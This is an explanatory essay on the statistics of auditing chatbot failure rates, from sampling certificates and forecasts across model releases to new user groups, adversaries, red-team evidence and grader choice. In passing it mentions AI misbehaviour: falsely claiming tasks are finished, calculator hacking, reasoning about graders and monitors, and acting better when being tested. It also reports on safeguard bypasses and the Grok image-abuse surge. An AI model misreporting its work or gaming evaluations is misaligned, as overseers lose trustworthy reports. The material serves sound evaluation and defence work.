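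An auditor who grades logged responses has no simulation error, so the 2.5 is more relevant to her than the 21. It measures how much one model's failure rates differed between two sets of openings, collected about ten weeks apart on average. A limit of three times the old rate, as in the auditor's density-ratio example, would have held in all 20 categories. This is encouraging for forecasts over a few months, but the comparison covers only one release. It also leaves out anything that might change how the system answers the same opening, such as new instructions from the company.

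### Conversations shaped by an old model

The openings in the simulation contain the old model's earlier replies, and users wrote their later messages in response to those replies. Suppose GPT-5.2 misreads a question about a lease and the user corrects it. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. In its own traffic, GPT-5.4 would receive that correction only if it had made the same mistake. It might instead have answered well and received a harder question about the lease, one that isn't in the log.

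The model affects which first messages people send, even though no reply comes before them in the conversation. If GPT-5.2 handled long contracts badly, some users would have stopped submitting them, and its logs would contain few such requests. Those users might try again with a better model, but the auditor could re-run every logged conversation with the new model and still learn little about how it handles long contracts.

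One possible remedy is to simulate the user as well and continue the conversation for several turns. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from this in preliminary experiments. Simulating the user would replace some of the old model's replies, but it couldn't supply conversations that users never started.

The small error from changed openings is evidence that these effects were modest between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, two versions of the same product released about three months apart. The researchers caution that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

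### Changes during a single deployment

Failure rates vary even while the same model is deployed. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within one deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. Changes between deployments were larger only above the 75th percentile. An auditor therefore can't assume that two months of traffic have the same failure rate just because the model name is the same.

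The cause of the variation is uncertain. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so changes in users' requests explain at most part of it. Chance must also explain some. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over the sampling period of about seven weeks, each week would have had about 27,000. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would then appear about three times a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

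The researchers took openings from a long period to cover a wide range of uses. After seeing the weekly rates, they thought the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. Their view is consistent with the case for giving recent data more weight, although they haven't shown how much doing so would have improved these forecasts.

### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's logs, so the company also tested forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Volunteers shared these chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each of three newer models, Williams and colleagues replaced the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations with one from that model, then graded the new reply.

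Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is a good result for conversations two to three years old, but the errors varied widely. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

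WildChat did worst on six categories linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out a task over many steps. These categories include false claims to have finished a task or to be working on one in the background. The average error in these categories was about 37 times as large as in the others, though a few extreme misses can dominate an average of this kind. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

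Old conversations can still expose new faults. When GPT-5.1 replied to the openings of WildChat conversations, it engaged in calculator hacking about as often as it had in real use, even though those conversations were collected before the behaviour appeared. The fault seems to have depended more on the model than on anything unusual in recent requests. Auditors can expect old traffic to be less useful for finding faults that appear only when people use new features.

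### Forecast error and sampling error

Suppose an auditor grades 300,000 conversations and finds 300 failures, a rate of 0.1%. The standard error of the count is about √300, or 17, so the 95% margin is roughly plus or minus 34 failures, or 11%. This puts the log's failure rate between about 0.089% and 0.111%. OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and an error of that size would put next month's rate at 0.057% or 0.175%.

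That comparison understates how large the forecast errors were relative to sampling error, because it sets an average forecast error beside a 95% sampling margin. With 300 failures, half of all samples would give an estimate within about 4% of the log's true rate, while half of OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5.

Sampling error matters again for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would appear 1.5 times on average in a random sample of 300,000 messages, and more than a fifth of such samples would contain no examples.

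### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from inputs that haven't yet caused a failure, because a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. They estimate the probability that each input will produce the bad behaviour, either by sampling many replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They then use the ten highest estimates from a small test to predict the highest probability among many more inputs.

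The method converts each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If ψ(n) is the score that one input in n exceeds, the researchers assume that for large n

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi(n)+b$$

and estimate a and b from the ten highest scores. This means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest input in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more reductions of a third bring it to about 2.05, so the forecast for the riskiest input in 100,000 is a 13% chance of failure.

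One test used 100,000 model-written requests for instructions on making each of several dangerous substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, underestimated the riskiest request much more often.

The forecast assumes that the test inputs and the future ones come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this by generating all the requests in the same way and then dividing them into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. The experiment therefore tests whether a pattern in a small sample continues in a larger one, but it has the weakness Berk and Freedman saw in splitting one data set in two.

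Jones and colleagues hope past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they note that attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new settings. They suggest updating the forecasts while a model is in use, which would make them less vulnerable to such changes. An auditor could use the method to detect danger in a log that contains no failures.

### Later releases

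OpenAI has continued to make simulation forecasts and publishes them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the GPT-5.4 card, which predated the study's amended forecasts, OpenAI estimated from GPT-5.2 conversations that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. The observed rate was 63.4 per 100,000. The amended forecast, which came from a more realistic simulation, was 36.5, so it was less accurate in this category.

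OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts for GPT-5.5 based on GPT-5.4 traffic and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. The next release should have provided a second blind test, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation had changed too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual rates. Such changes can have a large effect. The harassment forecast was about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 but 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next series. Yet OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of forbidden content on average, and it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both with the new method.

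OpenAI reported that a simulation of GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic had a median error of 1.2 times. This suggests that the simulation has become more realistic, but the figure doesn't include error from a change in traffic. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models on the same openings, so that any bias affecting both equally would cancel out. This comparison can show which model is likely to fail more often, even if both simulated rates are wrong.

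OpenAI has since applied the same approach to its coding tool. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulations of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI employees, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers' tasks differ. Even the employees' tasks seem to have changed between releases. The models reasoned more often about how someone might grade or monitor them than in the simulations for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI attributes to a shift in the conversations.

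### What one company's record can support

Only OpenAI has published comparisons of this kind between forecasts and later traffic, and it also built the models, the simulation and the grader. Other researchers can repeat the WildChat forecasts, but they can't check them without OpenAI's private failure rates.

This record is reasonable evidence that common failures in consumer ChatGPT will probably stay common, and rare ones rare, after a modest upgrade. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 16 of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of three. The record is much weaker evidence for forecasts about a hospital's enterprise account, which was outside the sampling frame, or about a model with important new abilities.

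She also can't use it to estimate how likely a large miss is. The study has 60 forecasts, but they come from only three releases, and one fault in the simulation or one change in the traffic can affect many categories at once. Even if releases were exchangeable, the next one would have a one in four chance of a larger worst error than any of the previous three. To reduce that chance to 5%, she would need 19 past releases, all with the same simulation and grader.

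## Inputs the log does not represent: new user groups and adversaries

The hospital's staff and patients have never used the assistant, so last month's log contains none of their conversations. After the purchase, they might send 2% of the assistant's traffic. The auditor can use her sample to bound the failure rate on the kinds of conversation in the log, but the sample gives her no information about the hospital's conversations, whose failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

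Let e be the share of future traffic that is of a kind the log lacks, r the failure rate on that share, and p the failure rate on everything else. The overall rate is

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,r$$

Suppose p, the failure rate on familiar traffic, is at most last month's ceiling of 0.1%. With e = 2% and r unknown, the auditor has to allow for r = 100%, so her limit on q is 0.098% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Even if she graded the entire log and found no failures, the limit would fall only to 2%. The density-ratio limit doesn't help either, because the ratio is infinite for any type of input the log lacks.

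A small test on the new traffic lowers the limit far more. Suppose the hospital runs a pilot, and the auditor draws 60 of its conversations at random and finds no failures. By the rule of three, r is at most about 5%, so two hours of grading cuts the overall limit tenfold, to 0.098% + 0.1%, or about 0.2%. Combining two 95% ceilings guarantees only 90% confidence. For 95%, she could calculate each ceiling at 97.5% confidence, which would take 72 pilot conversations with no failures and give an overall limit of about 0.22%.

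The number of conversations she needs to test depends on e, the new traffic's share of the total. If e grew to 20%, a ceiling of 5% on r would allow an overall rate of up to 1.1%. To bring the overall rate back to 0.2%, she would need to show that r is at most 0.6%, which takes about 500 clean conversations.

The hospital, though, should care about r itself. The overall failure rate can be 0.2% even if one in twenty of the hospital's conversations fails, because those conversations are a small share of the total.

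The auditor also has to forecast e. A company can estimate e fairly well when it chooses whom to admit, for example by signing a contract, but much less well when it opens a new feature to everybody.

### Missing groups and thinly covered ones

A group that makes up 1% of the log accounts for about 30 of the auditor's 3,000 conversations. If none of the 30 failed, the group's failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The upper limit of 0.1% for the whole log leads to a similar figure, because if all of those failures came from this group, it would fail 10% of the time. If the group grows to 20% of traffic, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises to 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 9.5%, or about 2%.

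That is about as high as the limit for the untested hospital, but the auditor can lower it using conversations already in the log. The log of ten million holds 100,000 conversations from the small group. If she draws 300 of them at random, grades them in ten hours and finds no failures, she can lower the group's ceiling to 1% and the overall limit to 0.28%. For a group missing from the log, she would need conversations from another source.

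A company can truthfully claim that it tested a group even if it used very few examples, so thin coverage is easy to mistake for good coverage. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits 21 resources for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. Developers often state that they evaluated a model "across N languages", and readers assume that each language received roughly the same scrutiny as English. The audit found that such claims routinely did not hold up when someone inspected the data for a single language.

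A good sample of a small user group may not represent that group after it grows. Anthropic found that Claude's longest-standing users were over-represented in AI research, manuscript revision and start-up fundraising, while its newest users were over-represented in haikus, sports scores and party food. It also found that use in some poorer countries is unusually complex, because technically minded early adopters still dominate there. An auditor who drew 300 conversations from such a country would learn how the system treats early adopters, but if the product then became popular there, most new conversations would come from people unlike them.

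### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Hospitals have already faced a version of this problem. Epic Systems, whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients, offers its customers models trained on data from a small number of hospitals. One model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for this model, based on studies at three sites. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

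In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 sets of results on the sepsis model from outside researchers. Across 922,754 patients, the model's AUROC was 0.65. In one study at the University of Michigan, alerts at the chosen threshold caught only 33% of sepsis cases.

Different patients may explain only part of the drop. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest two further causes. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection, and its developers had evaluated it against non-clinical outcome labels. Different labels can change a model's measured performance even when its predictions stay the same. One of the pooled studies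 gives cleaner evidence that the place matters, because the same researchers evaluated the model at all nine hospitals and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72.

Another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, performed about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported. Epic had published similar 95% intervals for the two models, 0.76 to 0.83 for sepsis and 0.75 to 0.84 for deterioration, each from three sites. Outside those sites, the sepsis model averaged 0.65 and the deterioration model 0.79. A hospital comparing the published intervals would have had no reason to trust one model more than the other.

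Epic's second version of the sepsis model did much better. Each hospital system can tune it on its own past patients, and Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits at four systems. Epic also switched to a different kind of model, so we can't credit tuning with all of the improvement. The sites still differed in ways that affect care. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Both papers advise hospitals to test such a model on their own patients.

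### New languages and younger users

For chatbots, the evidence about new groups comes mostly from purpose-built tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but 35 of its 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. Finding no unsafe replies to 75 English requests is consistent with a true English rate of up to 3.9%, and the observed rate in each of the other languages was higher than that.

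A new language doesn't always raise the failure rate. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) found that 14 models' replies to requests related to national security were less harmful in Korean than in English in nearly every comparison. This may be partly because the researchers had refined their attacks in English, against American models. When they made the same requests plainly, the closed models were still more cautious in Korean than in English, but the open models complied more often in Korean.

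The models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, sometimes about twice as often. If an auditor's rule counts needless refusals as failures, she could therefore find Korean worse than English, even though she would find it better if she counted only harmful replies. Without knowing the rule and the model, she can't guess even whether Korean traffic would raise or lower the failure rate.

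There is good evidence, though, that experience in some languages carries over to others. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* fits a statistical model with separate terms for a system's general robustness, the difficulty of each prompt and the difficulty of each language. When a whole language was left out of the fitting, the model predicted the results in that language with an AUROC of 0.875. This helps identify which attempts are likelier to succeed, but it doesn't put a ceiling on r.

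A log can also exclude users by age. OpenAI's Signals sample includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so an auditor who drew from it would see teenagers only if they had lied about their age. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, using scenarios that clinicians had written about mental health and relationships. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria, or 24.9% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to put safety first. With those instructions, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

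The auditor can't use 43.3% as r in the mixture formula. It is a share of criteria, not of conversations, and the clinicians chose difficult situations, while many real teenagers will want help with homework. She would need to know how often such situations come up. If they made up 2% of teenagers' conversations and the chatbot failed in half of those, they would add one percentage point to r, ten times the rate she certified for the log.

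She would also need results for the particular model. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven leading models for risks to children, and their failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4, so even a result for the previous version can be misleading. A test also has to imitate how the new users behave, as well as what they ask about. Mock and colleagues found that when a simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failure rates on questions of diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

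### People who look for failures

Adversaries differ from new user groups such as teenagers or Korean speakers because they choose inputs that they expect to make the assistant fail. Their inputs can therefore be rare in the log and still matter a great deal later.

Suppose one type of input always causes a failure and appears in ten of the ten million conversations in last month's log. A random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to grade about 2.6 million conversations. Her certificate is still correct, because it allows for up to 9,979 failures in the log and this input causes only ten.

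Then somebody posts the input on a forum, others copy it, and it grows to 1% of traffic. Next month's log contains 100,000 of these failures. The claim about last month is still true, but next month's failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the ceiling.

An attacker is likely to find such an input after enough attempts. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, someone who tries 3,000 inputs like those in the log has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure. The auditor uses the same calculation when all 3,000 of her sampled inputs pass. If the failure rate is one in a million, a thousand people making 3,000 attempts each would together have the same chance of causing a failure. These figures assume blind guessing, but real attackers learn from their attempts.

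The fastest documented spread of this kind required almost no skill. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared an image that his company's chatbot, Grok, had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's public account on X with requests to sexualise photographs of real people. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

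The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, counting men and children too. Neither estimated the share for the earlier nine days, so the change in the rate is unknown. But even if every earlier image had been sexualised, the later period would still have had nearly six times as many by the lower estimate. An auditor with a perfect sample of the December log could not have predicted this increase.

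The group's estimate came from a random sample of 20,000 images, which kept the sampling error below one percentage point. It also went out of date quickly, this time because X reacted. On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, it banned requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

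The auditor's certificate is an average-case claim, because it limits the failure rate across the inputs in the log, with each input counting as often as it occurred. A worst-case claim limits the failure rate on every input that anyone could send. For a chatbot that sometimes answers the same input differently, r(x) is the chance of a failure on input x, and the two claims concern

$$\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_x\, r(x)$$

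A low average tells the auditor very little about the maximum. The table compares two invented systems that have the same average failure rate.

| | Every input fails 0.1% of the time | One input in 1,000 always fails, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 3,000 random inputs | 95% | 95% |
| Share of inputs that fail more than half the time | 0% | 0.1% |
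| Failure rate on the worst input | 0.1% | 100% |
| Failures from sending the worst input 1,000 times | about 1 | 1,000 |

Jones and colleagues treat the chance of at least one failure, the share of unreliable inputs and the failure rate on the worst input as separate risks, and the table gives a reason to do so. A random sample is equally likely to contain no failures under both systems, so the auditor can't use the sample alone to tell them apart. The difference matters to an attacker, who would need about a thousand attempts for each failure from the evenly unreliable system but could find one bad input for the other and reuse it indefinitely. If the auditor's sample contains a failure, she can learn which system she has by resending that input several times.

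Worst-case claims about current chatbots are usually false. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of the safeguards meant to stop models giving harmful replies. The institute's experts found a general way around the safeguards in every system they tested. The government's press release about the tests, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the strength of protection varies between companies. A system that an expert can reliably defeat may still have a certified failure rate of 0.1%, because that rate is an average and few ordinary users try to get around a safeguard.

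No sample can establish a worst-case claim, because the assistant might still fail on an input nobody has graded. Support for such a claim has to come from how the system is built. For example, if the assistant has no connection to the hospital's prescribing software, no input can make it issue a prescription.

### When a certificate changes the traffic

People also act on the certificate, which can change the traffic. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome being predicted. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it predicts is likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

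They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once an organisation puts a model θ to use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this is the failure rate on the traffic the system will receive. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the risk of one model on the distribution that another model produced. A company that runs a new model on its old model's log measures the latter, but it wants to know the new model's failure rate on the traffic that model will receive.

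In their framework, the distribution depends only on the model, so the same model must produce the same distribution at two different times. But an audit can change the distribution without changing the model. Suppose a company will offer its assistant to clinics only if an auditor certifies a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The auditor certifies it, and the clinics join and soon send 10% of the traffic. If 3% of their conversations fail and the rest still fail 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is 0.09% + 0.3%, or 0.39%. A forecast of 0.1% would then be wrong because the company relied on it when it admitted the clinics. If the sample had contained a few failures, the company would have kept the clinics out and the mix of users would have stayed the same.

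Wider use can also attract attackers, who gain more from a failure in a hospital's assistant than from one in a novelty chatbot. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction because the attacker changes the input in response to the model. Reactions to a model can also lower its failure rate, for example when an audit finds a fault and the company fixes it.

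Perdomo and colleagues study when an organisation can deal with such feedback by repeatedly retraining its model on the latest data. They prove that the process settles if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the distribution. If either condition fails, it may never settle. Their theorem is about training rather than auditing, but it is a reason to expand in small steps and audit each one.

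The company could first admit clinics up to 0.5% of traffic. Even if all their conversations failed, the overall failure rate would be at most about 0.6%. The auditor would then draw 300 of those conversations at random and, if she found no failures, set an upper limit of 1% on the clinics' failure rate. If clinics then grew to 10% of traffic, the overall limit would be 0.19%. This assumes that later clinics resemble the first ones, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic joined early. Repeating the audit at 2% and 5% would give the auditor a chance to notice if later clinics differ.

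### Limiting the attackers' share

Attackers fit the mixture formula, with e as their share of future traffic and r as the failure rate on what they send. The auditor could estimate r for the hospital from a random sample of pilot conversations, but she can't do the same for attackers, because they keep the inputs that work and drop the rest. Once a working input circulates, r is close to 1 for the people copying it. A cautious auditor will therefore set r to 1 and ask how large e could become.

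If the company could guarantee that attacks would never exceed 0.1% of traffic, the overall limit would be about 0.2%, whatever the attackers found. Companies can restrict how much each account sends, require payment or proof of identity, and close abusers' accounts. X's decision to restrict images to paying users is some evidence that such measures work. But Grok's volume had already grown fourteenfold by then, so a cap based on the attackers' share of traffic in earlier months would have been far too low.

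How quickly the company responds matters as much as the cap. In a month of ten million conversations, an attack that takes up 1% of traffic causes about 3,300 failures a day. If the company blocks it after one day, the attack adds only 0.03 percentage points to the month's failure rate, compared with a full point if it runs all month. A company could support this reply with records of how quickly it stopped earlier attacks, which would be far more relevant here than another 3,000 graded conversations.

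A limit on the share of conversations that are attacks doesn't help much when each failure is serious. Attacks amounting to 0.1% of ten million conversations could still cause 10,000 failures. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies. But if a single failure could help somebody build a weapon, the company has to worry about whether any attacker will succeed, and the average failure rate hardly matters.

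### What a clean red-team result can prove

Companies look for such failures by red-teaming, which means having people or programs attack a system before outsiders do. A successful attack proves that the system can fail in that way, but a test that finds no failures is harder to interpret.

The simplest red-team test uses a fixed list of hostile prompts. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful replies to 520 such prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence. Without a further assumption, this result does not limit the failure rate in real use, just as the auditor's certificate does not limit next month's failure rate.

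Kaur also compared the prompts in two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This difference may not be a fault, because the prompts are supposed to resemble attacks and most users aren't attackers. It is unclear whether the prompts do resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection to compare them with.

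A list of prompts that produces no failures, like the auditor's clean sample, can hardly distinguish between two very low failure rates. A single failure is more informative, because one failure in 520 prompts is nearly twice as likely if the model fails on 0.01% of hostile prompts as if it fails on 0.005%. For common failures, a result with no failures can be the stronger evidence. A model that fails on 1% of hostile prompts would be expected to fail about five times in 520, so it would be surprising to see no failures.

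How much evidence a company should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially considers two failure rates equally likely, one twice the other, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Under Kaur's formula, the regulator then needs to see no failures on 915 prompts if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, and on about 92,000 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

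Skilled attackers adapt, which makes them better at finding failures but makes it harder to count the attempts that find none. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last, has made one attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate the evidence by counting each message separately. The correct unit is the whole campaign, and each repeat should be run from the start by a different person who shares no knowledge with the others. If five such campaigns all fail, the chance that a sixth of the same kind would succeed could still be as high as 45%. Bringing that upper limit down to 5% would take 59 failed campaigns. A popular product also faces many attackers. If 500 independent attackers each had only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%.

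A clean campaign, in which testers fail to break the system, is valuable evidence when the same testers would probably have broken an unsafe system but probably not an acceptable one. Suppose they succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe. Kaur equates this to the evidence from a clean result on about 4,400 fixed prompts when the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the testers succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a clean campaign is only 1.5 times as likely if the system is acceptable. A clean campaign may therefore tell the company little, even if the testers usually succeed.

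A company can estimate how often its testers would catch a real fault by having them attack a model known to have it. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how the testers did against them. A reader who sees only that the red team found nothing can't tell whether the system was strong or the team was weak. Even with a control, the result may make the system under test look better than it is if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

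Red teams also tend to know older attacks best. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* describes an attack that had worked about 83% of the time against a model from 2023. Researchers who tried it again in 2026 found that developers had largely blocked it. But attacks of another kind in the same languages still succeeded between 42% and 71% of the time, and a test built from the older attack would have missed them.

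A company can learn more from a red team by asking how long the team took to break in. AISI found that its experts needed more and more time to get past the safeguards of some models, at least for certain kinds of harmful request. Fewer people can find an attack that takes longer to discover, which should keep the attackers' share of traffic down. That protection lasts until somebody publishes the attack, because others can then copy it quickly.

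## How an auditor can state the narrower claim

The auditor can give the hospital a true and useful claim if she describes the log precisely and keeps any forecast separate. Suppose her log covers October 2026, she grades the sample in November, and the hospital wants to know about December.

### What the auditor has to name

A reader should be able to tell which conversations a certificate covers and how the auditor reached her figure. The table lists the details she needs to give.

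| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Product and model version | Readers apply the result to an updated model or a different product |
| First and last date | Readers take an old result for a current one |
| Sampling frame and exclusions | Readers assume that the result covers, say, enterprise customers |
| Selection method | Readers can't tell a random draw from a pile of flagged conversations |
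| Sample size and failures found | Readers can't check the ceiling, since 0.26% could come from three failures in 3,000 conversations or none in about 1,160 |
| Rule, grader and grader's error | Readers compare rates from a strict grader and a lenient one |
| Ceiling and confidence level | Readers take the ceiling for the failure rate itself |
| Populations not covered | Readers extend the result to next month or to one group of users |

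For the running example, she could write:

> In October 2026, version 4.2 of the assistant handled 10,000,000 conversations. After the month ended, the auditor used a random-number generator to draw 3,000 of them from the complete log, each with the same chance of selection. A reviewer graded every response in the sample against version 2 of the company's conduct rules and found no failures. With 95% confidence, this reviewer would find failures in at most 9,979 of the logged conversations, or about 0.1%. In a separate test, the reviewer recognised all 50 known failures. Allowing for failures the reviewer might miss raises the 95% upper limit to about 0.13%. This certificate does not cover conversations after 31 October 2026, other versions of the assistant, or the failure rate for any particular group of users.

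The 0.13% figure combines two limits, each at 97.5% confidence so that both hold at least 95% of the time. The clean sample shows that failures this reviewer would find make up at most 0.123% of the log, and the test on 50 known failures shows that the reviewer catches at least 92.9% of failures like those. Dividing 0.123% by 0.929 gives 0.13%.

The grader is worth describing in detail because a different one can change the result more than sampling error does. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that turns a written description of a behaviour into a test and runs it. In one test, GPT-5.5 held 120 conversations with a simulated user, and a grader judged whether each was free of deception. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, 82% passed, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at 90% confidence. On the same transcripts, 80% passed with Claude Opus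 4.7 as the grader and 95% with Grok 4.3.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave almost the same total, but they disagreed about 26 of the 120 transcripts. Of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. Each also ranked itself first of three systems, so the choice of grader changed which system looked best. An auditor who names only "an AI grader" therefore omits a detail that could reverse a comparison between products.

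The pass rate also depends on the grader's instructions. When Fogliato and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to flag any plausible sign of deception, about 80% of transcripts passed. When they told it to flag only unambiguous evidence, more than 90% passed. The number of separate checks in a rule can change the rate too. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable conversations on each of ten independent checks, it will fail almost 10% of acceptable conversations overall. A company that splits one broad rule into ten narrow ones could therefore see its failure rate rise even if its system behaves the same. The auditor should attach the full rule and the grader's instructions to the certificate.

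### Wording that claims too much

A company's marketing department might shorten the certificate to this:

> The system fails less than 0.1% of the time.

Almost every word overstates the result. "The system" covers every version and every kind of customer, and "fails" covers every kind of fault, but the reviewer checked only one set of rules. The present tense extends the result to current and future traffic. "Less than 0.1%" presents an upper confidence bound as a known fact, and "of the time" doesn't specify whether the company is counting conversations, responses or hours.

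A press release could mislead with accurate numbers:

> An independent audit of 10 million conversations found no failures.

The reviewer read 3,000 conversations, and the other 9,997,000 could include thousands of failures. The words "of 10 million conversations" present the size of the log as the size of the sample. The company could truthfully write that the audit found no failures in a random sample of 3,000 conversations from a log of 10 million.

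The next version is more dangerous because it looks careful:

> Based on a random sample of 3,000 conversations, we are 95% confident that at most 0.1% of conversations with the assistant are failures.

The statement includes the selection method, the sample size, the ceiling and the confidence level. But the phrase "conversations with the assistant are" has no dates, so a hospital would naturally read it as including its own future conversations. The 95% confidence level then seems to apply to a prediction that the random draw does not support. Changing the phrase to "conversations with version 4.2 of the assistant in October 2026 were" removes the prediction, though the company should still name the rule and the reviewer.

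### How financial and security auditors treat the future

Auditors in other fields have long had to limit their claims in this way. In the United States, many listed companies must have an auditor examine their internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Under *AS 2201*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective on a stated date. The report must also warn that projecting the opinion to future periods carries the risk that "controls may become inadequate because of changes in conditions", or that people will follow them less closely. The PCAOB's *AS 2201 ARM Amendment* lists this warning as a required element of every such report.

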